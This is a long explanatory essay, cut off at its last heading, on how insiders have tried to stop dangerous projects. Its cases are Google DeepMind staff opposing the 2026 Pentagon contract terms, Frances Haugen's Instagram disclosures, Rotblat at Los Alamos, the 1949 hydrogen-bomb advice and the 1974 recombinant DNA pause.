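On January 9, 2026, the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts allowing "any lawful use". Anthropic's existing contract ruled out lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the company would not remove those limits. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it until the 27th to remove them. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that could frighten off its other customers.

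The limits mattered because, according to legal experts who spoke to Beatrice Nolan, the law lets government agencies buy personal data from commercial brokers and have AI analyze it, which could in practice amount to mass surveillance of Americans.

Hundreds of employees at Google and a smaller number at OpenAI signed the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided". They argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid that the other would give in, and that this could work only if neither knew the other's position. They asked their leaders to keep to the same two limits as Anthropic. If the companies had refused together, managers could not have used the excuse that a rival would do the work anyway, but every important supplier had to take part. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline.

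OpenAI said its agreement protected the same limits, though some analysts found wide loopholes in it. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Anthropic challenged its designation in court, and a judge later called it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

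### Alex Turner's campaign inside Google

Turner began in January by trying to end Google's sales of cloud services to immigration agencies, after federal agents had shot two people dead. He soon widened his campaign to include the Pentagon. Google had already ignored a large petition about immigration enforcement, so he doubted that another would work. He guessed that the company could cope with losing a hundred ordinary research engineers but not ten of its best, and perhaps not even Jeff Dean alone. Dean, Google's chief scientist and one of the leaders of the Gemini project, had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

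On February 26, Turner posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel urging the company to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 colleagues responded with a heart. He contacted them privately because he understood that Google disapproved of open organizing in large channels. Within a day or two, about 250 people had signed a petition asking Dean to act.

Dean did take some action in March, when he signed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. He was the only Google executive to take a public position. Eighteen people at DeepMind signed the brief, eight of them at Turner's request. Soon afterwards the *New York Times* reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google, because it had dropped Maven in 2018 after staff protested and the brief made them worry that it would back out again.

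Turner used his vacation to write a 25-page proposal with contract language that Google could offer the Pentagon. The proposal would also have created a seven-person review body, with two members from Google Cloud, that could delay a contract for up to ten days. Google's leaders could overrule the body, but all the company's AI employees would learn of it from a yearly report. This very limited stop authority relied on managers not wanting their staff to know that they had ignored advice.

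At lunch on March 17 Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner will not describe the rest of their conversation. On April 1 Turner sent the proposal straight to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. One of them referred him to subordinates. They seemed excited by the proposal but said he would not hear back for months, and he never received an evaluation.

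Throughout March, senior managers assured Turner that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not accept "all lawful use". He wrote a memo predicting that they would accept it, citing the company's government contracts and exposure to antitrust cases.

Academics gave less help than in 2018. At a conference in Paris in February, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI asked its audience whether the association should support Anthropic, and nearly everyone raised a hand. Stuart Russell, who chairs its steering committee and had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" from the stage. But by Turner's account, the association then dropped a promised poll of its members and never made a statement.

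Turner wrote all this after he had lost, and the people he criticizes may remember it differently. Because the final agreement contained no binding limits, he infers that Dean never threatened to resign. That is reasonable, but Dean could have made the threat and failed to secure any.

### The agreement of April 2026

In late April more than 600 employees signed the letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. Turner signed too, although he thought a ban on all classified contracts was the wrong limit to set. The press reported the agreement on April 27 and 28. Google did not announce it to its staff, and Turner learned of it late at night from a chat group.

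The agreement states that Google's AI "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Beatrice Nolan that these words do not legally bind the Pentagon. Google cannot veto particular uses, and it must adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, thought that OpenAI's contract gave a firmer guarantee on surveillance, though he warned that OpenAI had published only part of it. On May 1 the Pentagon named eight companies, including Google, that had agreements covering its classified networks.

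Google withdrew from bidding for one drone contract after an ethics review, which Turner counts in the company's favor. But reviewers can only assess uses they know about, and under the classified agreement, the military does not have to tell Google how it uses Gemini.

### Google's reasons

Google has serious reasons for working with the military. When it revised its principles in 2025, it pointed to global competition in AI and called on companies and governments to cooperate on national security. Other countries will build military AI whatever Google does. If the best engineers in democracies refuse to help their own armed forces, those democracies may become less safe without the world becoming more peaceful. Many of the Chicago scientists had joined the atomic bomb project for a similar reason, when they still feared that Germany would build a bomb.

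There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use". Voters choose the government, and Congress and the courts restrain it, whereas nobody elected Google's executives or researchers. A military also has good reason to avoid a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation. But a company that declines to sell something is not overruling the government, and Congress has not yet written rules for much of what AI makes possible.

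Refusing the terms would also have been risky for Google, because the Pentagon had just shown what it might do to a company that refused. Other companies had already accepted, so a refusal would not have kept AI off classified networks. Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military and would continue to do so.

Hassabis, who had helped write the 2025 revision, told employees that the principles had not really changed. He prefers influence from the inside to formal checks, and has said that a governance board would probably fail just when it was needed. Turner replies that an executive faces the same pressure with less scrutiny and more to lose, and that the agreement shows how little Hassabis's influence achieved. He also argues that Google could have offered to allow only the military uses it approved of, but accepts that the Pentagon would have refused. In April,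 Google probably had to choose between these terms, or slightly better ones, and no agreement.

### The resignations

Turner left after Google signed the agreement. When he published his account in July, he knew of only one other person who had left because of it, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android.

Dean announced his departure on August 5, the day Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become chairman. Turner praised Dean for honoring his pledge but acknowledged that nothing public connects his exit to the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported in August that DeepMind employees blamed the low mood on delayed models and earlier departures as well as "a bruising internal fight over defense contracts". If Dean did leave over the agreement, he left too late to change its terms, and a threat to leave in March might have had much more effect.

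Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer in London, had worked on making electricity grids more efficient. After she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, and a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles about Nimbus in internal channels. Breese reports that Google deleted those containing the word "genocide", citing a rule against aggressive language. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, using sick leave and vacation. She formally resigned on October 20.

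Liguori then criticized Google in public, although her contract barred her for life from disparaging the company. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of her former colleagues joined an internal discussion of that clause. In early November a Google executive told the British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticize Google after leaving. Liguori had helped win former employees more freedom to speak, but the military contracts did not change.

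### Comparing the two years

| Factor | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | About 4,000, nearly 5% of Alphabet's staff | About 600, later about 1,000, or roughly 0.5% |
| Labor market | Technology companies were hiring heavily | Layoffs had weakened most engineers, but leading AI researchers were still scarce |
| Internal forums | Open mailing lists and an internal social network | Google had closed many of them |
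| Rival suppliers | Available, and later took over the work | Several had already accepted the Pentagon's terms |
| Government pressure | No threat against Google | The Pentagon had just punished Anthropic |
| Contract | $9 million, according to Greene, and due to expire | A new agreement, on top of a 2025 AI contract worth up to $200 million |
| Management's position | Unsettled, with no published rule on weapons | Openly in favor of defense work |

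The share of employees who signed a protest letter fell by about 90% between 2018 and 2026, partly because colleagues had become harder to reach. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told the reporter Beatrice Nolan that Google had learned from that protest to close mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues had never heard of the 2026 letter. Managers had hidden projects from staff before, such as Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, but employees in 2018 could spread the news more easily once they found out.

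The number of signers may matter less than it seems, since many of the later signers worked on AI itself. Laura Nolan also blamed layoffs and cost-cutting for weakening employees, and the DeepMind researcher added that automation was reducing the need for them. These pressures apply less to DeepMind's own researchers. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the laboratory has not had layoffs in years and worries about losing people. So some employees still had a great deal of bargaining power, but few used it. Turner had expected a coalition of senior staff to be fragile, because Google could break it up by offering a few of them very large bonuses to stay.

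Competition from rival suppliers cannot by itself explain the difference, because Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir all wanted military work in 2018 and Google still left Maven. Money does not explain it either, because both contracts were tiny compared with Alphabet's annual revenue, which had already passed $100 billion before the Maven protest.

Government pressure was new, and it gave companies more to lose by refusing. But Anthropic, a much smaller company, faced the threat first and still refused, so companies under this pressure did have a choice. Anthropic's leaders had already committed themselves to the two limits, while Google's had spent several years moving away from such limits.

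For this reason management's position probably mattered most. In 2018 Google's executives were embarrassed by Maven before the staff objected, as Li's email shows, and they had never defended military AI in public. The protest pushed them in a direction some of them already leaned. By 2026 management had dropped the weapons pledge, obtained the clearances and told employees it was proud of the work. Two cases are too few to separate these causes with much confidence, especially because the Pentagon's pressure and the rivals' agreements came within weeks of each other.

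### The London union drive

Some of DeepMind's employees in London now want the right to refuse projects on moral grounds, whatever their managers think, and an independent body to oversee ethics. In May 2026 members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted by 98 percent to seek recognition, which would mean Google had to bargain with a union on behalf of the staff. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) attributes the drive to widespread concern about the pledge that Google abandoned in 2025. A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in May that the staff as a whole had not voted.

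Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. If such talks fail, unions can ask the Central Arbitration Committee to force an employer to recognize them, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The same unions had already brought a case about Google UK to the committee in 2025, according to the committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025). Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Google also agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces.

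As of December 1, the ballot had still not taken place. It will cover about 1,200 people, and the organizers hope more than half will vote.

Winning recognition would not by itself give anyone the right to refuse a project. Google argues that the law entitles a union to bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts employees work on. The unions' application is no broader, since Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks for bargaining on "Pay, Hours & Holidays". To get more, the union would need Google's agreement. Liguori believes the company could not tolerate a strike by the people who maintain Gemini, though she says nobody is close to calling one.

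Even a right to refuse would protect the employee more than it would obstruct the project, because Google could give the work to somebody else. It would start to resemble the authority to stop the project only if enough people with the same rare skills refused together, as the nine engineers did in 2018.

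## Did Frances Haugen's disclosures stop Instagram for children?

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, acted alone, unlike the Google employees who pressed their company with hundreds or thousands of signatures. She copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to the *Wall Street Journal* and the government. The newspaper published research from those files about Instagram's effect on teenagers. Thirteen days later, on September 27, 2021, Facebook paused its plan for an Instagram for children under 13, and it has never launched one.

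The documents probably explain why the pause came when it did, but the project already had powerful opponents.

### The order of events in 2021

The controversy began with an earlier leak in March, when BuzzFeed News obtained an internal post in which an Instagram executive told staff about the plan. Consumer groups and politicians quickly asked Facebook to drop it, according to *Facebook Pauses Development of “Instagram Kids”* (2021), a statement by the privacy organization EPIC. On May 10 a coalition of 44 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with the same request, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's Office's *AG Slatery Leads Coalition Urging Facebook to Abandon Launch of Instagram Kids* (2021).

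Haugen left Facebook that month. She had worked on political misinformation, not on Instagram, but researchers posted their findings on an internal message board that employees in other departments could read.

In August 2021 two senators asked Zuckerberg for the company's research on young people's mental health. Facebook sent six pages that included none of its own studies, which it called proprietary. A month later the *Journal* reported on those studies in the Facebook Files, its series based on Haugen's documents. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) quoted a 2019 slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

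Facebook published a rebuttal on September 26 and announced the pause the next day. Its head of safety testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30. Haugen revealed her name in a television interview on October 3 and testified on October 5, so her appearances cannot have caused the pause. She told the senators she would be surprised if Facebook did not keep working on the product.

### What Instagram's researchers had found

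The one-in-three figure came from a survey about difficult experiences, which researchers presented in November 2019. The researchers asked users in six countries whether they had recently had certain problems, on Instagram or anywhere else. Users who said yes might then get further questions about one of those problems, including whether Instagram had made it better, worse or had no effect on it.

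Fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the questions about body image, according to Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, a copy of the slides with the company's comments. So the "one in three" were fewer than 50 girls, all of whom had already said they were unhappy with their bodies. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of more than seven percentage points.

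Facebook's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, published more of the girls' answers:

| Problem the girls reported | Instagram made it better | No effect | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | About one in three |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |

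Body image was the only one of twelve problems for which more girls chose "worse" than "better". The *Journal* had mentioned that most teenagers could manage the effects of comparing themselves with others, but it had not mentioned these favorable results. Still, Facebook was inconsistent about what the survey could prove. Raychoudhury cited it as evidence that Instagram helped struggling teenagers, while the company insisted in its comments on the slides that the survey could not measure Instagram's effects. That limit would apply to girls' reports of feeling better as much as to their reports of feeling worse.

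A second study, from October 2019, combined a survey of about 2,600 American and British teenagers with discussions among 40 others recruited because they were struggling. According to one slide, teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression, and this reaction was "unprompted". But the discussion guide included a question about how social media might make someone's mental health worse, though the teenagers may have raised the subject before being asked. The *Journal* also reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13 percent of the British and 6 percent of the Americans traced those thoughts to Instagram. According to Facebook, only 16 people in the whole survey had said so.

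Outside researchers also thought the evidence was weak. The psychologist Candice Odgers told Michigan Public (2021) that decades of larger studies of young people and media had produced "mostly null" results.

Haugen's files contained more than these two studies. Wells and colleagues also described surveys of tens of thousands of people in 2021, which Facebook had combined with its own data on what those users saw, and an experiment in which Instagram hid the number of "likes" on posts. Hiding likes made no measurable difference to well-being, but executives urged Zuckerberg to launch the feature anyway because parents and the press would take it as a sign that Instagram cared, though Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, publicly admitted that the change had done little. The executives' advice is evidence about Facebook's motives, regardless of the size of any survey.

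### Did the documents cause the pause?

The best evidence that the disclosures stopped Instagram for children is the timing of Mosseri's decision to pause it. Shortly before the *Journal* published the research, he told the paper that the product was still in the works, although the attorneys general had objected four months earlier. He paused it less than two weeks after the article appeared. The main things that had changed were the publication of the documents and the Senate inquiry that followed.

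Facebook had also turned down child-safety campaigners in 2018, when about a hundred experts and organizations asked it to close Messenger Kids, its chat app for children under 13.

Mosseri (2021) gave a different explanation for the pause in *Pausing ‘Instagram Kids’ and Building Parental Supervision Tools*. He said the company needed time to listen to parents, experts and regulators and to show them why the product was valuable. He denied that the pause was an admission that the project was a bad idea. He argued that children were already lying about their age to get onto Instagram, and that YouTube and TikTok already had versions for them. Facebook's version would be for 10- to 12-year-olds, with no advertising and with parents in control.

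This may have been a sincere defense of the product, but it does not explain the timing. Facebook had known about the objections since the spring and could have consulted parents without stopping work. Mosseri also used the announcement to dispute the *Journal*'s reporting, so he clearly had it in mind. Senator Ed Markey, quoted in PetaPixel's *Facebook is ‘Pausing’ Development of Instagram for Kids* (2021), said Facebook was "heeding our calls" but should abandon the project.

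Without Haugen's documents, Facebook would probably have kept developing the product that autumn. Whether Facebook would have launched it is less clear, because the attorneys general could have sued and US privacy law already made it difficult to collect data from children under 13.

The earlier opposition also made the documents more effective. The research concerned teenagers, and Haugen mainly demanded outside oversight of Facebook, not an end to Instagram for children. But because somebody had leaked the plan for that product in March, politicians who read about the research in September could demand that Facebook end a specific project. Whoever leaked the plan therefore deserves some of the credit that usually goes to Haugen.

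### What replaced Instagram for children

In February 2026 Zuckerberg told a Los Angeles jury that Meta, formerly Facebook, had discussed an Instagram for children under 13 but never made one, according to Reuters' *Meta's Zuckerberg denies at LA trial that Instagram targets kids* (2026). Meta had used some of the work for teenagers. Mosseri had promised to adapt the project's parental controls for them, and Instagram introduced such controls in March 2022. In September 2024 it began putting users under 16 into Teen Accounts, which have stricter privacy settings and give parents more control.

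Meta continued to develop products for younger children. Engadget's *Meta will let kids under 13 use WhatsApp with parent-managed accounts* describes accounts, announced in March 2026, in which a parent approves a child's contacts and groups. The accounts are limited to messaging and calls, so they lack the stream of photos and videos that worried Instagram's critics.

The pause did not keep children off Instagram, either. At the Los Angeles trial, a lawyer showed jurors a 2018 presentation with the argument that to win over teenagers, "we must bring them in as tweens". Another executive described the company's age limits as "unenforced (unenforceable?)" in an email to Zuckerberg. A supervised version might have been safer for children already using Instagram, but it might also have attracted many others who would otherwise have waited.

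### Arturo Béjar's warnings

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, returned in 2019 as a consultant on Instagram users' well-being. On the day Haugen testified, he emailed Zuckerberg and other executives about a survey in which roughly one in eight users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous week. Béjar says Zuckerberg never replied. He presented his evidence to the Senate two years later.

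In 2025 Béjar and a group of academics and campaigners tested 47 of Instagram's safety features for teenagers and judged that only eight worked fully. Meta said their report misrepresented its tools. In August 2026 Béjar testified at the states' trial against Meta in Oakland, California. He described the company's approach to users under 13 as "don't ask, don't tell," according to Ortutay's *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies* (2026). Meta had tried to block his testimony because he had deleted Signal messages, but the judge allowed it, according to Daily Journal's *Whistleblower can testify at social media addiction trial despite deleted Signal messages* (2026).

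### From the leak to the courtroom

An internal document can give outsiders with legal power information they can check, question executives about and use to justify demanding more documents, whereas a petition shows managers how many of their employees object. After the *Journal*'s reports, attorneys general from both parties opened an investigation of Instagram that led to the states' lawsuits in 2023, as Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) recounts.

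The states could then use discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit must hand over relevant records. EPIC says their case relied heavily on internal research and messages obtained this way. By then Haugen herself mattered much less. When Meta wanted to use evidence about her in its defense, a federal judge doubted that it was relevant (Yuan, 2025, *US judge questions Meta whistleblower's relevance in social media addiction case*).

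The research was also useful in court despite its small samples, because the states accused Meta of misleading the public as well as harming children, and a claim of deception depends on what a company knew and what it said. At the Oakland trial, Mosseri confirmed that Meta had never disclosed how few teenagers used "Take a Break", a feature meant to limit their time on Instagram. The figure was 1.8 percent, according to The Next Web's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less* (2026). Meta had told the public only that more than 90 percent of people who turned the feature on kept it on.

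On August 26, 2026, eight days into the trial, Meta agreed to pay the states up to $17.1 billion over ten years without admitting wrongdoing. About 30 percent of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar terms. Meta must limit teenagers to two hours a day unless a parent allows more, and block their access overnight. Children under 13 may not use Instagram or Facebook, according to *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026). This seems to rule out reviving the 2021 plan while the terms last. When the states announced the settlement, it still needed a court's approval.

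Haugen's documents helped start this process, but the states also needed favorable rulings. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts decided that the federal law protecting websites from liability for their users' posts did not automatically protect Meta from claims about its own designs. Meta also lost a related case in New Mexico, with a judgment of nearly $1 billion, the same month it settled. Facebook had paused the children's product less than two weeks after the *Journal*'s article, but the settlement took almost five years.

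### Meta's restrictions on research after the leak

In August 2021 Facebook had told the senators that it kept its research confidential so that employees could discuss it frankly. But that October, after the leak, the *New York Times* reported that the company was closing some internal discussion groups about safety to most employees.

In September 2025 six current and former Meta researchers gave Congress documents about the company's virtual-reality products. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified that Meta's lawyers had suppressed or altered research on dangers to children. According to the *Washington Post*, Meta had changed its rules for studying sensitive subjects within weeks of Haugen's disclosures. Meta suggested that researchers involve lawyers, whose confidential advice courts usually cannot demand to see, or write about their findings less directly. Meta denied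 suppressing research and said that since 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on subjects including young people's safety.

Judges have disagreed about whether Meta can keep its lawyers' advice to researchers secret. A court in Washington, D.C., ruled in 2025 that certain messages were not confidential because Meta had probably sought the advice to hide its potential liability. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* quotes the judge's finding that lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their work. Meta called the discussions routine and denied that anyone had deleted findings. In July 2026, an appeals court declined to overturn the ruling, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had supported Meta. But *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California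 took the opposite view of certain documents about Meta's research on young users.

If a company responds to a leak by doing less research on its product, the next insider has less evidence to disclose and managers know less about the product. At the Oakland trial, a lawyer for the states asked Mosseri whether Meta's lawyers had limited the data he saw.

The settlement may make the public less dependent on employees willing to copy files, because it requires an independent auditor with broad access to Meta's information and the right to take concerns to the attorneys general (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). However, if Meta decides not to study something, the auditor will have no study to review.

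## Does it help to object early?

Facebook paused Instagram for children in 2021, before launching it, so it had no users to disappoint. Thiokol's engineers objected to the Challenger launch the evening before, when the shuttle was already on the pad. The contrast suggests that insiders should object as early as they can, although they usually know less about a project's dangers at that stage, and some early objections have failed completely.

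### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). One of his examples was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution they would cause.

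The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the harms of a young technology stay hidden for so long because the technology is still changing, and many of its effects appear only after people have built it, sold it widely and come to depend on it.

Collingridge was writing about society as a whole, but insiders can sometimes see a danger much sooner than the public. Six weeks before the 737 MAX first flew, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor. The dilemma is less severe for such people, though they still have to persuade managers to worry when there has been no accident.

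### Do managers cling to failing projects?

Projects become harder to stop partly because the remaining cost shrinks as money is spent. A company shouldn't start a project that will cost $100 million and bring in $50 million. But once it has spent $90 million, finishing costs only $10 million more and still brings in $50 million, so a rational manager would finish.

Psychologists have also investigated a less rational cause, escalation of commitment, in which people keep investing in a failing course of action because they chose it. In 1976 Barry Staw asked 240 students at the University of Illinois to play a company's financial officer. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research and development, while others learned that a previous officer had chosen. Staw then showed them five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or declined further,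 and gave them another $20 million to divide between the two.

In Staw's experiment, students who had chosen which division to fund gave it more of the new money when it was doing badly than when it was doing well. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, ran seven similar tests on advertising and product design and found little sign of this effect. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated Staw's procedure closely with 400 people online. Those who had made the first choice gave their division less after bad results than after good ones.

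| Experiment | Share given to own first choice after bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| Staw, 1976 | 65% | 46% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, 1993 (average of seven tests) | 54% | 55% |
| Dhanda and colleagues, 2025 | 42% | 57% |

Dhanda and colleagues found that after bad results, people gave an average of $8.4 million to a division they had picked themselves, compared with $7.0 million when somebody else had picked it. But *Escalation of Commitment Is Independent of Numeracy and Cognitive Reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) found no such difference among 365 Polish speakers. *Escalating Commitment to a Failing Course of Action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) used a redesigned experiment and found that people reacted differently to bad news if they had made the original investment and lost money on it.

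Even Staw's result does not prove that his students were irrational. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students had too little information to know which division was the better investment, so they could have justified either choice.

The experiments moderately support the idea that people favor projects they chose, and weakly support the idea that bad news makes them invest more. They involved imaginary companies, so nobody risked a career by admitting a mistake. An insider may still do better by raising an objection with someone who did not start the project.

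### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team and lived for a time with its leader, James Chadwick. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that General Groves came to dinner in March 1944 and remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because he had joined to prevent a Nazi victory and the Soviet Union was still an ally. When it became clear late that year that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, he asked to go home.

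The laboratory's intelligence chief responded by showing Chadwick a thick file that accused Rotblat of being a spy who planned to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the bomb's secrets. Rotblat had in fact broken a security rule by meeting somebody in Santa Fe on a private matter, though with Chadwick's permission. The rest was easy to disprove, and the intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless. He still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat agreed with Chadwick to say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland.

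Rotblat left the Manhattan Project and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, more than seven months before Hiroshima, but the work continued without him. He was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds, according to Holdren in *Retrospective*.

Rotblat left before the Chicago scientists protested, but late in the project. The Army had already built its factories and was training a bomber squadron. He asked only for permission to leave, and because he was forced to keep silent, his colleagues could not learn from his example. Leaving did free him from work he thought wrong, and he turned to medical physics and to campaigning against nuclear weapons, for which he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

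Rotblat later asked why others had stayed. The most common reason he heard was curiosity about whether the bomb would work, and these scientists wanted to debate its use only after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed most of the scientists had no moral qualms. He also called the work "an addiction", a remark quoted in Scientific American's *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*.

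The physicist Lise Meitner, who had helped explain nuclear fission, objected even earlier by declining to join the Manhattan Project, but her refusal had no more effect on the project.

### The hydrogen bomb advice of 1949

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, some American scientists and officials wanted an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, which would use an atomic bomb to ignite heavy hydrogen. The explosion would have no natural limit, because this fuel was cheap and designers could keep adding more.

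The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee of scientists about the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, at a meeting chaired by Oppenheimer on October 29 and 30, 1949. Work on the Super had gone slowly since 1946, mainly because scientists could not find a way to study the reaction in a laboratory, according to the Nuclear Museum. The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years.

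None of the eight members present supported such an effort. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build the Super. One explosion could devastate hundreds of square miles, so using it would kill vast numbers of civilians, and they warned that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They did not think an American program would deter a Soviet one. They argued that if the Soviets used a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its atomic bombs.

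Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the promise to depend on the Soviet response. They proposed inviting all nations to renounce the weapon, and thought other countries could probably detect a test without inspectors. The whole committee also offered the military an alternative by recommending new work on atomic weapons, including more effort on battlefield bombs.

The advisers had most of the advantages that the Chicago scientists had lacked in 1945. The government had asked for their opinion before deciding, they had met the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and nobody had yet found a working design. They also did not face Collingridge's problem of unknown harms, since everyone could see what such a bomb would do to a city.

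Truman still ordered the work to go ahead on January 31, 1950, three months after the advisers' first meeting. The Commission had told him that the question could not "be finally resolved within the Commission", in a memorandum printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. When the advisers met again in early December, none of them wanted to change their advice.

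Fear of the Soviet Union was the main reason the United States pursued the hydrogen bomb despite its scientific advisers' objections. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* recounts that, besides the Soviet atomic test, officials had seen a communist coup in Czechoslovakia, the blockade of Berlin and communist victories in China. Edward Teller, the bomb's strongest advocate, had told Enrico Fermi in 1945 that if the weapon was possible, Americans could only delay it by some years.

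The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviets tested a smaller thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and a more powerful type in 1955. Six of the advisers had thought it far from certain that the Soviets would have such a weapon within a decade. They look too hopeful in hindsight, but nobody can know how fast the Soviets would have worked if the Americans had held back.

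Some opponents of the hydrogen bomb ended up helping with it. Fermi had called it "necessarily an evil thing", but he later did calculations for it at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer dropped his opposition after Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a promising design in 1951. He later said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it.

In 1954 the government used Oppenheimer's earlier advice against him in the hearings that ended his security clearance. Under questioning, he acknowledged that the statement he had signed opposed the hydrogen bomb program itself, not just a crash effort, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*.

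### The recombinant DNA pause of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumors in rodents. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at another laboratory, called Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues and put off the experiment.

Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed a simpler way to join DNA from different organisms and copy the combined DNA, known as recombinant DNA, in bacteria. Many more laboratories would soon be able to do such experiments. Scientists at a conference in the summer of 1973 asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and the Academy turned to Berg.

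In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*, "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules". They asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would combine DNA from animal viruses with DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The signers admitted that they had no proof that the experiments were dangerous. Cohen and Boyer, who had invented the method, also signed, so they were asking for limits on their own work.

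The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments held for seven months, with no known violations. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk, but that some of the most dangerous experiments should still not be done. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the research it funded. It began relaxing them within a few years because the feared accidents had not happened.

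Berg's group partly answered Collingridge's dilemma by asking for time to find out how dangerous the experiments were. This request was easy to accept, and it limited the harm the group would do if its fears were wrong. A permanent ban would have held up the production of human insulin in bacteria, which scientists achieved in 1978.

The timing helped too. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, after which investors would have had money at stake in any pause.

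The scientists also did not know that the Soviet government was setting up a secret program to use modern genetics in biological weapons. If American officials had known, some would surely have argued that the United States could not risk waiting, even for seven months.

### Mirror life

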